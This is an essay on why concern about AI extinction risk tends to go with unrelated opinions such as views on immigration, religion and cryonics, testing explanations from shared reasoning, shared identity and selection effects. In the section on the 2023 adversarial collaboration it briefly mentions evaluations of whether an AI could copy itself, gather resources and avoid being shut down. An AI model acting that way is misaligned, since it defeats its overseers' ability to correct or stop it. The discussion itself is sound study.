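# Why views on AI risk go together with unrelated political and social opinions, and how to test the explanations

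## What it means for unrelated opinions to go together

Nora and Paul, two invented members of an online forum, disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could drive humanity extinct. Nora puts the chance this century at one in five, and Paul puts it below one in a thousand. Nora is also an atheist, wants her country to admit more immigrants, and has paid for cryonics, the freezing of a body after death in the hope that later medicine can revive it. Paul goes to church, wants fewer immigrants, and thinks cryonics is a waste of money. A regular reader of the forum who knew only their answers about extinction might have guessed the rest, even though a forecast about AI does not determine how many immigrants a country should admit.

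A belief cluster is a set of opinions that the same people hold together more often than chance would produce. Political scientists have studied such clusters in party politics for more than sixty years. The claim that AI-risk concern (how likely or serious a person thinks large-scale harm from AI is) goes together with distant opinions is newer and much less tested. Distant opinions are those that neither imply a view on AI risk nor give direct evidence for one. Whether the regular reader's guess would beat chance has to be tested, and the answer may differ between forums.

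Experts' views on extinction risk from AI differ widely enough to need explaining. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, thinks it is effectively zero.

### The camps and where they meet

Four positions recur in public argument about AI. People in AI safety worry mainly that a powerful system will pursue goals at odds with human interests and that nobody will be able to stop it. People in AI ethics worry mainly about current harms, such as discriminatory automated decisions and the mistreatment of workers, and trace them to social causes. Accelerationists, many of whom use the label "effective accelerationism" or e/acc, want technology to advance faster and expect it to solve problems like poverty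 and war. A fourth group doubts AI's abilities and regards most talk of transformative machines as hype.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, describe the safety and ethics camps in much these terms, but warn that the descriptions are stereotypes. They think one root difference is real: safety people believe engineers will eventually be able to build agents beyond anyone's control, while ethics people consider the chance of this negligible for the foreseeable future. But the two camps support many of the same policies, and neither trusts technology companies to police themselves. The ethics camp also shares much of the doubters' impatience with hype, so the boundary between those two groups is unclear too.

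Nor do the camps line up neatly with left and right. Bristow and his co-authors found people on both sides of politics who take uncontrollable AI seriously, and people on both sides who do not. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, notes that Steve Bannon, the populist strategist, and Elizabeth Warren, the progressive senator, ended up on the same side of an AI bill. (Justen discloses that his employer takes money from Coefficient Giving, a large funder with a stake in these debates.)

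"Worried about AI" can therefore mean different things. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter that asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Over 30,000 people signed. Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers who also work on AI's harms to society and thought the letter put speculative dangers ahead of present ones. A signatory and a critic could both tick "very concerned" on a survey that asked about AI in general, so a survey result is hard to interpret without knowing whether the question was about extinction, some lesser catastrophe or everyday harm.

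Much of the argument about extinction developed on a few connected websites. According to an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in March 2009 as a community blog about clearer thinking, and seeded it with essays he had written for an earlier blog, Overcoming Bias. Scott Alexander soon became a regular contributor. Around 2013 he started his own blog, Slate Star Codex, which later became Astral Codex Ten. The Effective Altruism Forum serves a related movement, whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Because readers move between these sites, surveys of two of them may count some people twice.

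Reddit, where users run their own topic forums called "subreddits", has a different crowd. For *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), researchers read sample posts from candidate subreddits and chose 25, of which fifteen were anti-AI, four pro-AI, two mixed and four general. The four general ones supplied about 766,000 of the 932,000 posts, so the 19 subreddits with a declared side produced relatively few of the posts. People in these communities may oppose AI for reasons unrelated to extinction.

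### Converse's idea of constraint

The standard vocabulary for belief clusters comes from *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964), by the political scientist Philip Converse. He used the word "constraint" for how well one could predict a person's other attitudes from one known attitude. In his example, an American who opposes expanding Social Security, the state pension, probably also opposes federal aid to education and steeply progressive income tax. Constraint comes in degrees, and researchers can measure it.

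In Converse's second sense, constraint is the probability that a person who changes her mind about one thing will feel compelled to adjust her view of another. Opinions can have one kind of constraint without the other. Nora's view of extinction might predict her view of immigration quite well today, but if she lowered her estimate tomorrow to match Paul's, her view of immigration might not change.

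Converse then asked where constraint comes from. Part of it is logical, since nobody can consistently want higher government spending, lower revenue and a healthier budget balance all at once. But logic constrains opinions only when a person considers them together, and people often don't. Converse reported that Americans who favoured more welfare services also tended to be more insistent on tax cuts. He cited an experiment by the psychologist William McGuire, who scattered the parts of a few syllogisms through a long questionnaire for students and never pointed out the connection. A week later the same students gave noticeably more consistent answers, apparently just because they had met the ideas close together. By that reasoning, people who regularly argue about AI should hold more consistent opinions about it than people who only answer a survey question about it.

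Psychological constraint is looser. A few general postures, such as a belief in the survival of the fittest, connect many specific opinions, which seem to the believer to follow logically. An outsider may find the combination baffling. Converse's example was the Shakers, a celibate sect who dressed plainly, held property in common and withdrew from the secular world. They prized machinery and built a prototype of the washing machine, though a visitor who knew the Amish would have expected them to shun machines.

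Converse thought the social sources mattered most, and he distinguished two. The first is a person's place in society, which brings particular interests and information. He compared the result to a spurious correlation, in which two things go together only because both depend on a prior third thing, now called a confounder. The second is the way ideas spread. Very few people ever fit many opinions into a system, and everyone else receives the system as a package, learning "what goes with what" but often not why. Converse expected that most Americans of his day knew that Communists were atheists, but that few could explain the connection.

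Which opinions go together can also change over time. In the 1960s, the American temperance movement looked like a natural ally of the small-town Republican right. About eighty years earlier, it had important allies on the urban left, who argued for that alliance just as well.

Converse's larger thesis was that politicians and activists hold tightly organised opinions, while ordinary voters hold a loose mixture of liberal and conservative ones. Coppock and Green (2022) place this thesis at the forefront of public-opinion research half a century later. Converse also warned against inferring followers' beliefs from those of their leaders. This warning applies to AI as well. If a well-known writer on extinction risk holds an organised set of views about cryonics, diet and physics, that is weak evidence about his readers' views.

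### What "unrelated" means

Converse's sources help to distinguish surprising correlations from ones that anybody should expect. For example, a person who thinks that government regulation in general usually does more harm than good has an obvious reason to oppose new rules for AI. Joshi's *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?* gives the similar example of a libertarian who thinks the state should provide police, courts and little else. This person's answers on health spending, unemployment insurance and housing subsidies are predictable because all three depend on that one premise.

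Immigration and AI extinction lack any such obvious premise, but philosophers have found it hard to say exactly what makes two issues unrelated. Joshi calls two issues "orthogonal" when a position on one does not commit a person to a position on the other. Hedden, in *The Rational Partisan*, objects that this definition counts too many pairs of issues as orthogonal. Support for state-funded health care does not strictly commit anyone to supporting state-funded schools, yet the two are plainly connected. The philosopher Michael Huemer had proposed that two beliefs are unrelated when neither, if true, would be evidence for or against the other. Hedden objects that once a cluster of opinions exists, the pattern of who believes what can itself become evidence. Suppose Nora has good reason to think that the people who are right about AI are usually right about other things. Their view of immigration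 then gives her some reason to share it, although AI and immigration have nothing to do with each other.

Hedden fixes this by counting only the evidence that bears directly on each question and leaving out evidence about who believes what. Two propositions A and B are then unrelated if P(A | B) = P(A), meaning that learning B is true would not change the probability of A. This seems roughly true of immigration and AI extinction. One could connect them, for example through jobs, but the connection would be indirect and weak.

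Other pairs of opinions are more closely related. Views on cryonics and AI risk both depend on how far technology will advance, and someone who expects machines to surpass human scientists has some reason to expect better medicine too. A religious person who believes that thought requires a soul has a reason to doubt that a machine could ever think. Relatedness is therefore a matter of degree, and a correlation between concern about AI risk and views on cryonics would be less puzzling than an equally strong one with views on immigration. Support for AI regulation must also be kept separate from concern about AI risk, since a person may expect catastrophe and still think that governments would only make it worse.

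### How to read a correlation

Researchers usually measure the strength of such a link with the correlation coefficient, r. They convert each person's two answers into distances above or below the group average, in units of standard deviations, which measure how widely answers spread. They then multiply each person's two distances together and average the products over everybody. The result lies between −1 and 1. It is positive when people who score high on one question tend to score high on the other, negative when they tend to score low on the other, and zero when there is no straight-line relationship.

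Suppose that concern about AI risk correlates at r = 0.13 with an opinion on an unrelated topic. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variance in one answer that can be linearly predicted from the other, which is 0.13 × 0.13 = 0.0169, or about 1.7%.

A large survey can easily detect a correlation of this size. Chance alone moves r by roughly one divided by the square root of the number of respondents. With 100 respondents that is 0.1, so a true correlation of 0.13 could easily be missed. *ACX Survey Results 2025*, from the Astral Codex Ten blog, covers 5,975 people, which reduces the chance error to about 0.013, a tenth of that correlation.

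This correlation is nearly useless for guessing about one person. If both answers follow a bell curve, someone who knows that Nora is above average in concern about AI risk, and bets that she is also above average on the other question, will win about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

Immigration and gun control, two issues that divide the American political parties, provide a comparison. Joshi reports data that a researcher named Cullen gathered from 406 online participants, in which the view that illegal immigration is a serious problem correlated with support for stricter gun control at r = −0.385. The correlation is negative because people who agreed with one statement tended to reject the other. Joshi compares this with the correlation between height and weight among male college students, which is about 0.4. On the same bell-curve assumption, a bet at that strength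 wins about 63% of the time, so even on issues that divide the parties, predictions about an individual will often be wrong.

### Three claims that people confuse

Someone who says that AI views "come as a package" may mean that opinions about AI correlate with one another. They did in an American sample of 403 people, whom Travis M. surveyed in October 2025 for *Study Report*. The survey covered sixteen AI-related problems, from deepfakes and job losses to superintelligence, and measured how much each one concerned people. Those who were more concerned about one problem tended to be more concerned about the others. Every pair of concerns correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.48.

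The same data give little support to the separate claim that opinions about AI correlate with opinions on distant subjects. Neither political alignment nor religiosity predicted a person's overall level of concern. More conservative respondents worried slightly less about AI-driven inequality (r = −0.22) and about AI bias and discrimination (r = −0.16), but inequality and discrimination are already partisan subjects, so these results hardly show a link between distant opinions. The closest result to an exception was that people who called themselves spiritual worried a little more. Travis M. asked about concern, not the probability of extinction, so politics could still be linked to extinction estimates.

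The remaining claim is that the average member of some community holds an unusual set of views. This claim causes the most confusion because it seems to imply that views on AI risk correlate with unrelated opinions, which it does not. Imagine a forum of 1,000 people, 600 of whom fear extinction from AI. If 480 of those 600 are atheists, and so are 320 of the other 400, then 80% of each group is atheist. The forum has 480 worried atheists, but knowing a member's view of AI doesn't help predict whether that member is an atheist, so the correlation (r) between the two within the forum is zero.

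Now add 1,000 members of the public, of whom 100 fear extinction and 200 are atheists, again with no link between the two views. In the combined sample, 71% of the worried are atheists, against 38% of the unworried, and r rises to about 0.31. This correlation comes entirely from mixing two different populations. An observer who compares forum members with everyone else will see a strong pattern, but will be wrong to apply it to Nora and Paul, because both belong to the forum. A sample can also hide a link. In a subreddit where practically everybody opposes AI, that opinion cannot predict anything, because it hardly varies.

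Where concern about AI risk correlates with unrelated opinions, there are three main explanations. The shared-reasoning explanation is that people apply the same thinking habits or general premises to many questions, an idea Yudkowsky explored in his essay *The Correct Contrarian Cluster*. The shared-identity explanation is that people adopt the positions of their own groups and reject those of rivals. Labels such as TESCREAL, which critics coined for a bundle of movements around AI, may encourage this by making the groups easier to identify. Selection effects, the third explanation, arise when the process that determines who joins a community or answers a survey creates or hides a correlation. In Berkson's paradox, for example, two traits with no link in the population become linked among the people selected. More than one of these explanations can apply, and a confounder such as age or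 education, Converse's "prior third thing", could produce the same pattern without any of them.

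## The explanation from shared reasoning habits

Eliezer Yudkowsky published *The Correct Contrarian Cluster* on LessWrong in 2009, and people were still debating it on Tumblr six years later. He thought that someone who believes explosives brought down the World Trade Center is more likely than average to believe in homeopathy too, although he had no experiment to cite. His explanation was that some people have a lasting willingness to defend unpopular views, so one unpopular view is a sign of others. He called this tendency the c-factor, or general contrarian factor.

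He didn't expect every contrarian view to go with every other. Someone with extreme left-wing views is unlikely to hold extreme right-wing ones, and views that merely sound odd may attract different people than low-status views do. But he said there would be no c-factor if a statistical analysis sorted contrarian ideas into separate ideologies with no correlation between them.

Contrarians are often mistaken, so Yudkowsky next tried to separate out those who disagree with the majority for good reasons. His example was the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Some people believe it after learning some physics and probability theory and working out which physicists to trust, while others believe it because it would be cool if Jesus were Batman in some other world. Yudkowsky expected the first group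 to be atheists more often than average and the second to be more open to homeopathy. The correct contrarian cluster consists of people like those in the first group, along with the views they tend to share.

Most of what the majority believes is true, so such a cluster matters only if the majority is badly wrong about something important. Yudkowsky's examples were religion, cryonics and diet, not AI risk. To extend the argument to AI risk, one has to treat concern about it as another contrarian belief of uncertain truth and ask whether careful contrarians tend to hold it.

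### Anchors and a correctness factor

Yudkowsky preferred to judge arguments on their merits, but for cases where that fails he proposed a poll. A researcher would ask ten thousand members of the intelligentsia about a long list of contrarian views, including some of uncertain truth. The list would also include a few "slam-dunks", questions whose answers Yudkowsky considered nearly certain. He could think of three: God does not exist, many-worlds is correct, and there are no philosophical zombies (imagined beings physically identical to humans but without consciousness). If people who gave all three answers were much more likely than other contrarians to believe in cold fusion, he would look into cold fusion more seriously.

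To search the answers for a "correctness factor", he suggested singular value decomposition. The researcher puts the answers in a table M, with a row for each person and a column for each question, and enters +1 for yes and −1 for no. The method rewrites the table as a sum of simple patterns:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each pattern, u is a list with one score for each person, v is a list with one weight for each question, and σ is the pattern's overall strength. The first pattern's prediction of Nora's answer to a question is σ₁ times her score times the question's weight. The first pattern is the one that fits the real table with the smallest total of squared errors, and each later pattern does the same for whatever the earlier ones left over. The technique had worked well on Netflix's film ratings, where a viewer's scores on a few patterns predicted her opinion of films she hadn't rated.

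A correctness factor would be a pattern in which all the anchors have large weights in the right direction. The weight on cold fusion, or on AI risk, would then show which way people with high scores lean on that question.

However, the calculation finds agreement without using any information about which answers are true, so only the anchors justify the label "correctness". Yudkowsky saw part of this problem. His three anchors have more in common with one another than with a subject like nutrition, and a wider set would be more likely to include a mistake. A commenter objected that publishing the anchors weakens them, because people who want to look rational can now profess the approved answers. The anchors are especially weak on LessWrong, where a reader may believe in many-worlds and fear AI simply because Yudkowsky argued for both.

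### Alexander's four problems

Scott Alexander restated the idea on Slate Star Codex (2015) by asking whether there is a "General Factor of Correctness". People who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others. Perhaps, similarly, people who are right about the minimum wage are also right more often than chance about artificial sweeteners and quantum mechanics. If so, one could look for good economists among people who believed, when it was still a fringe view, that humans reached the Americas before the Clovis culture. Alexander was only half joking about the idea, and he listed four problems with it.

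The simplest way to score well on a list of controversies is to agree with the experts every time, but a factor that rewarded this would not help find people who can improve on the experts. Alexander's remedy was to score only disagreements with expert consensus, adding a point for each one that turns out right and subtracting a point for each that turns out wrong.

Correctness might also be the same thing as intelligence or education. Alexander's readers objected that Newton studied alchemy and that the chemist Linus Pauling thought huge doses of vitamin C could make people healthy. Alexander suspected that such cases are memorable because they are exceptions. The general evidence he found was mixed. Neither IQ nor education made much difference to belief in climate change, but more intelligent people seemed more comfortable with nuclear power.

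His third worry was that a few very bad reasoners could produce the whole factor. Imagine 1,000 people answering two unrelated factual questions. For 900 of them, the chance of a right answer is 60% on each question, and their two answers are uncorrelated. The other 100 are badly confused about the world and are right only 20% of the time. Across all 1,000 people, the two answers correlate at about 0.06. A researcher who saw only this overall correlation might conclude that some people are unusually wise, when it comes only from including the 100 confused people.

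The last problem is that a correctness factor might only measure calibration, which wouldn't be very interesting, since training can improve calibration. A person is well calibrated if 70% of the things she calls 70% likely happen, and so on for other percentages. The LessWrong entry *Calibration* explains how this differs from accuracy. Someone who is 60% confident in every prediction and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but less accurate than an overconfident person who is 99% confident and right 90% of the time.

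### The calibration analysis

Alexander then tried a small test. He took data from LessWrong's reader survey, made up what he called a "very ad hoc" measure of calibration, and looked at what it predicted. The Slate Star Codex post gives these results, to which the last column adds the share of variance (the correlation squared):

| Variable | Correlation with calibration | p-value | Share of variance |
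|---|---|---|---|
| IQ | 0.14 | 0.01 | 2.0% |
| Belief in global warming | 0.13 | 0.01 | 1.7% |
| Global catastrophe item | −0.08 | 0.01 | 0.6% |
| Support for immigration | 0.06 | 0.048 | 0.4% |
| Support for the "human biodiversity" movement | −0.10 | 0.002 | 1.0% |

The human biodiversity movement holds that genes explain differences between races in traits such as intelligence. Alexander printed the correlation between calibration and support for the movement without a minus sign, but he wrote that better-calibrated people supported it less.

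Alexander reported that better-calibrated people believed more in catastrophic risk, although the correlation between calibration and the catastrophe answer is negative. *2011 Survey Results*, from an earlier edition of the survey, gives the statement as "Humanity will make it to 2100 without a catastrophe killing >90% of us", so a higher number means more optimism. If the later edition kept this wording, the negative correlation means that better-calibrated people were slightly more worried, as Alexander reported. The statement covers every kind of catastrophe, including nuclear war and pandemics, so the result is only loosely about AI.

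Two details favour the shared-reasoning explanation. Alexander says the links with opinions were independent of IQ, which partly answers his second problem. The survey also did not ask for probabilities about immigration or human biodiversity, so the links can't all come from some people being better at giving probabilities.

But the effects are tiny. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 52% of respondents who are better calibrated than average would also support immigration more than average, compared with 50% if the traits were unrelated. A correlation of 0.06 with a p-value of 0.048 implies roughly 1,100 respondents, and in a sample that size chance alone typically moves a correlation by about 0.03.

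Alexander also checked an unstated number of variables and listed only the links he found. If he had tested twenty opinions with no real connection to calibration, he would have had a 64% chance of getting at least one result below the usual cutoff of 0.05. A common correction divides the cutoff by the number of tests, so the cutoff for twenty tests would be 0.0025. Only the human biodiversity result would pass that cutoff, and the immigration result barely passes the uncorrected one.

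Even if every number in the table is right, calibration alone would produce a correlation of only about 0.08 × 0.06, or 0.005, between worry about catastrophe and support for immigration. That is too small for an ordinary survey to detect. A rough measure of calibration understates its true correlation with each opinion, but even if a perfect measure doubled both correlations, their product would be only about 0.02. So the effect of good calibration, at least, is much too weak to explain a belief cluster that anyone would notice.

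It is also unclear whether poor calibration is a sign of poor reasoning. Researchers often find that people are right about only 60% of the opinions they hold with 80% confidence, and conclude that people are irrationally overconfident. Dorst (2021) argues in *Being Rational and Being Wrong* that this conclusion requires a general account of how being rational relates to being right, which the existing studies lack. Community membership alone could also produce Alexander's pattern, if long-standing LessWrong readers both practise calibration and absorb the site's opinions.

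Alexander found the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments more encouraging. In the Good Judgment Project, a few thousand ordinary people estimated the chances of international events, such as a North Korean missile launch. The same small group consistently beat everyone else, and reportedly outperformed intelligence analysts with access to classified information by as much as 30%. One of them was a pharmacist who said she didn't know much about international affairs. The tournaments are better evidence of a skill than the survey, because the forecasts could be checked against what happened. But they covered only one subject, and Alexander wanted to know whether the same people could also forecast sports results or global temperatures.

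### Shared premises instead of shared skill

People can also reason alike without reasoning well. If they start from the same general premises, they will reach similar conclusions on many questions, and if a premise is false, they will make similar mistakes. In this version of the explanation, a belief cluster is no evidence that its members are more reliable than other people.

One such premise is materialism about minds, the view that thinking is a physical process. It removes the objection that a machine without a soul could never think, and it makes cryonics more plausible, because a preserved brain might preserve the person. Two of Yudkowsky's three anchors, atheism and the rejection of philosophical zombies, follow quite easily from materialism. A "correctness factor" built on these anchors could therefore turn out to measure acceptance of materialism.

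Expected-value reasoning connects a different set of views. An outcome's expected value is how good or bad it would be multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people comes to 80 million expected deaths, so people who reason this way treat a 1% risk of extinction as an emergency. The same habit can lead someone to pay for cryonics despite thinking it will probably fail. People who also weigh foreigners' interests equally with their compatriots' have a reason to favour immigration, because migrants from poor countries often gain a great deal. Expected-value reasoning affects how seriously people take a given probability of extinction, but not the probability itself, so a survey that records only the probability would miss its effect.

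Trust in abstract argument is a third candidate. The argument that AI could cause human extinction has several steps, each about things that have not happened yet. Some people accept a conclusion once they can find no flaw in the steps, while others assume that a long argument about the future probably contains a flaw they haven't noticed. The same difference could lead people to disagree about cryonics or the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics.

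### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, including Tetlock, examines in unusual depth what separates people who worry about AI risk from people who don't. Rosenberg and Karger work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods. In the team's 2022 tournament, AI experts thought extinction from AI this century was much more likely than skilled generalist forecasters did, and neither group persuaded the other. In April and May 2023, the team brought 22 people together to find out why.

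Eleven participants were sceptics. Nine of them were "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records of the kind Tetlock identified, and two were experts in relevant fields. The eleven concerned participants were all experts, referred by the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the study's funder (now called Coefficient Giving). Over eight weeks they all read, made forecasts, and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

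The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year for at least a million years. The median estimate fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics. Even this small change was partly due to outside events, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

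Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years explained little of it either. The participants looked for "cruxes", questions due to be settled by 2030 whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would have narrowed the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

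Despite their different headline forecasts, the two groups agreed on much else. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, so their disagreement can't have been about whether machines can match human minds. The sceptics also took small probabilities seriously. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", as an expected-value reasoner would. The sceptics put the chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, compared with the concerned group's 40%.

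The two groups disagreed about how fast things change. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinctions that often followed the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as the loss of large mammals as humans spread across the continents. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future.

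This last difference looks like the kind of general reasoning habit the explanation depends on, but two commenters on the institute's own summary, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, questioned this. One pointed out that nobody had checked whether the concerned participants also trust long arguments on other subjects. If they do so only for AI, they may be defending a conclusion they already like. Another suggested that the habit could result from the disagreement, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to argue for it step by step, while a sceptic can point out that nothing like it has ever happened. The institute's ideas for further research include testing whether the same difference appears in other debates and whether it depends on personality or professional training.

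How the groups were chosen also limits what the study can show. Most sceptics qualified through a forecasting record, and the concerned participants through the recommendations of a community that takes AI risk seriously, so any difference in their thinking could come from those backgrounds. Both groups said that one of the most informative things they could learn by 2030 was whether their own peers had changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think people probably treat their peers' views as evidence, but could not rule out conformity. A journal version, Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025, but the forecasts are from early 2023, and both groups may well answer differently now.

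The study is also a problem for anyone who hopes that a General Factor of Correctness would vindicate concern about AI risk. Alexander's best candidates for having this factor were Tetlock's top forecasters, and people in the study with similar records put the risk at about one in a thousand. A researcher who used forecasting records as anchors might conclude that the sceptics are the reliable ones, while one who used Yudkowsky's three philosophical anchors might favour the worried. Neither set of anchors is obviously right, since the forecasting records come from short-range questions and nobody has checked the philosophical anchors against events.

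### Is a package of views evidence against its holders?

Huemer and Joshi, the philosophers whose definitions of unrelated issues appeared earlier, draw nearly the opposite conclusion from belief clusters in party politics. Suppose two parties give opposite answers to ten unrelated yes-or-no questions. A loyal member of one party must think her side is right about all ten and the other side is wrong about all ten. Someone who flipped coins would get about five right, and would miss all ten only once in 1,024 attempts. She must therefore think her opponents are "anti-reliable", meaning worse than chance on one subject after another, which ignorance alone wouldn't explain. Joshi finds it hard to think of a plausible psychological explanation for that. More likely, neither side formed its views by following the evidence, in which case she should be less confident of her own.

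The argument is strongest when two packages of opinions mirror each other. Skilled reasoners should converge on true answers, but unskilled ones should scatter, because there are many ways to go wrong. Suppose half of a population is right 80% of the time on every question and the other half only guesses. Being right on one question would then correlate with being right on another at 0.10. If the skilled half were always right, the correlation would be 0.33. Joshi reports a stronger correlation, 0.385, between views on illegal immigration and gun control, though the comparison is rough because his respondents were not split into equal halves of experts and guessers. Weak correlations, like the ones in Alexander's analysis, can arise without anyone doing worse than chance.

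Concern about AI risk may escape the objection for the same reason, if the people who reject that concern don't share a package of opinions. People who dismiss extinction risk range from ethics researchers to accelerationists, so the explanation doesn't have to assume that all of them are reliably wrong about immigration or diet.

Another reply is that anti-reliability is less mysterious than Joshi thinks, because one false premise, or trust in one bad source, can produce many false conclusions. The partisan then doesn't have to believe that her opponents have a strange talent for error. But if her own ten opinions all come from one premise or one trusted writer, they are likely to be right or wrong together. A commenter on Slate Star Codex gave the example of two groups whose opinions each have a common cause other than good reasoning. There may be an even chance that all of a group's members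 are right and an even chance that none are. Being right about nine old controversies would then be much weaker evidence about the tenth than nine independent successes would be.

Hedden's point that other people's beliefs can be evidence helps the partisan somewhat more, because it means a cluster can form without anyone being irrational. But the partisan's grounds for trusting those people have to come from outside the cluster. If she trusts them because they agree with her, her reasoning is circular.

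Contrarians face a version of the objection that doesn't apply to party members, because there are ready explanations for why contrarians might be wrong across many subjects. Alexander himself suggested one in 2010, in *Intellectual Hipsters and Meta-Contrarianism*. When one side of a question has obvious points in its favour and the other has only subtle ones, people can show intelligence by defending the subtle side, even if it is wrong. Very clever people may then distinguish themselves from the merely clever by attacking the subtle position. He thought this happens only where the truth is hard to establish, as it is with forecasts about AI.

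*Losing Faith In Contrarianism* (2024) attributes the spread of contrarian opinions to what people like to read. Many people read a lively argument that schooling is useless, but almost no one reads the dull literature review showing the opposite. The writer had taken several such views seriously, including Robin Hanson's claim that medicine does little for health, and found that they did not hold up when he read the other side. One commenter replied that contrarians had been right about AI, cryptocurrency and COVID. Another answered that contrarianism wasn't what had made them right. Either showing off or a taste for entertaining reading would produce a cluster of unrelated contrarian opinions, almost regardless of whether they were true. Yudkowsky's proposed poll could distinguish such a cluster from a correct one only if its anchors were sound.

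### What the explanation predicts

If reasoning skill connects people's opinions, tests of that skill should predict those opinions. One well-known test, the Cognitive Reflection Test, consists of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, how much is the ball? Many people say ten cents, but the answer is five. Another well-known kind of test, scales of "actively open-minded thinking", asks people whether they agree with statements such as that one should look for evidence against one's own beliefs. These scales are easier to fake than the puzzles, and may partly measure which virtues a person's community admires.

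For such a test to account for a correlation of 0.13 between extinction concern and some distant opinion, it would have to correlate with each at about 0.36, because the correlation it produces between them is the product of those two. That is far above anything in Alexander's table. Holding the test score constant should then reduce the correlation between the two opinions to about zero. Without that control, the correlation should also appear among people who have never visited LessWrong or a similar site, and on subjects with no group loyalties attached, such as the settlement of the Americas. Better reasoners should agree with each other more than worse reasoners do. If they instead disagree more, as Dan Kahan found for numerate partisans on politically charged questions, they are using their skill for something other than finding the truth.

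Shared premises predict a more uneven pattern. Concern about extinction should go together most strongly with opinions that depend on the same premise, so its link with cryonics should be stronger than its link with gun control. The link with cryonics should weaken when researchers compare only people who agree about the premise. It should also be weaker if the survey asks about deepfakes instead of extinction, because people can worry about deepfakes without trusting a long argument. A change of premise should change several opinions together. If Nora stopped trusting long arguments about the future, her estimate of extinction risk should fall and she might cancel her cryonics contract, but she would have no new reason to change her mind about immigration.

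## The explanation from shared social identity

Suppose Nora had no opinion about immigration when she joined the forum. The members whose posts about AI she admired wanted more immigration, the people who made fun of those posts wanted less, and within a year she wanted more too. No premise links her opinion about immigration to her opinion about AI, and she may reason no better or worse than Paul. Converse thought most people acquire their political opinions in roughly this way, as a package.

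A position can become a sign of membership without anyone planning it. If half the people in a town belong to some group, and 80% of members but only 20% of everyone else think AI could cause extinction, then a stranger who expresses that view has an 80% chance of being a member, and others may treat her as one. Members then have a reason to mention the view if they hold it and keep quiet if they doubt it, which makes it an even better sign. Newcomers learn the view from people they already trust. Those who dissent may lose friends or readers, or work if the community also employs people.

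Several motives could drive this process. Some people conform, giving the group's answer to avoid the consequences of disagreeing. They may privately believe something else, in which case their anonymous survey answers would fit the cluster less well than their public posts. Others believe what their allies say because they trust them and can't check everything themselves. If Nora has found the forum's regulars careful about AI, she may take their word on immigration, but she would stop if she learned that they had never looked into it. Hostility to rivals can shape someone's views even when their own side has no position. Paul may dismiss extinction risk because people he dislikes keep talking about it, although nobody at his church has ever mentioned AI.

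Trust is the easiest of these motives to defend because, as Hedden argued, other people's beliefs can be evidence. But researchers can't distinguish trust from the other two motives with a survey that records only what people believe.

### Alliance theory

In *Strange Bedfellows*, Pinsof, Sears and Haselton (2023) propose an alliance theory of political beliefs, in which people choose allies, argue on their behalf, and end up with whatever beliefs those arguments require. They reject the common view that political beliefs come from abstract values like equality, tolerance and authority.

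People prefer allies who can offer something in return and allies who resemble them, because shared habits and expectations make cooperation easier. They also prefer allies who have the same friends and enemies (a property called transitivity), because such allies are less likely to fight each other or switch sides. These preferences reinforce themselves, since allies imitate one another and take up one another's quarrels. A small early accident can therefore lead to a coalition that looks arbitrary to outsiders.

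*Evolutionary Origins of Political Ideology* (Pinsof, 2018), an earlier statement of the theory, describes how people then defend their allies. They play down the harm their allies do, exaggerate the harm their allies suffer, and attribute their allies' successes to merit and their failures to bad luck. In a national American survey, for example, liberals showed less compassion than conservatives for the elderly, a group that leans conservative, despite liberals' reputation for compassion.

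Opinions about discrimination show the same pattern. In Pew Research Center data that Pinsof and colleagues examined, 34% of Democrats and 14% of Republicans said that atheists face a lot of discrimination, while 23% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans said the same of evangelical Christians. If members of one party were more sensitive to discrimination in general, they should have been more likely to say this about both groups.

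Pinsof's dissertation tests the theory on the 2016 American National Election Study, a survey of 4,271 people. He compared two ways of predicting support for a policy. One used feelings about the groups involved, such as Democrats and Republicans, Christians, or gay men and lesbians. The other used a four-question scale of egalitarianism, with statements such as that society should do whatever is necessary to give everyone an equal opportunity. The results for six of the policies were:

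| Policy | Variance explained by group attitudes | Variance explained by egalitarianism | Drop in egalitarianism's effect with group attitudes held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable Care Act | 50.3% | 18.0% | 85% |
| Government health insurance | 33.1% | 19.0% | 65% |
| Government aid to African Americans | 45.3% | 21.7% | 79% |
| Affirmative action | 25.7% | 10% | 90% |
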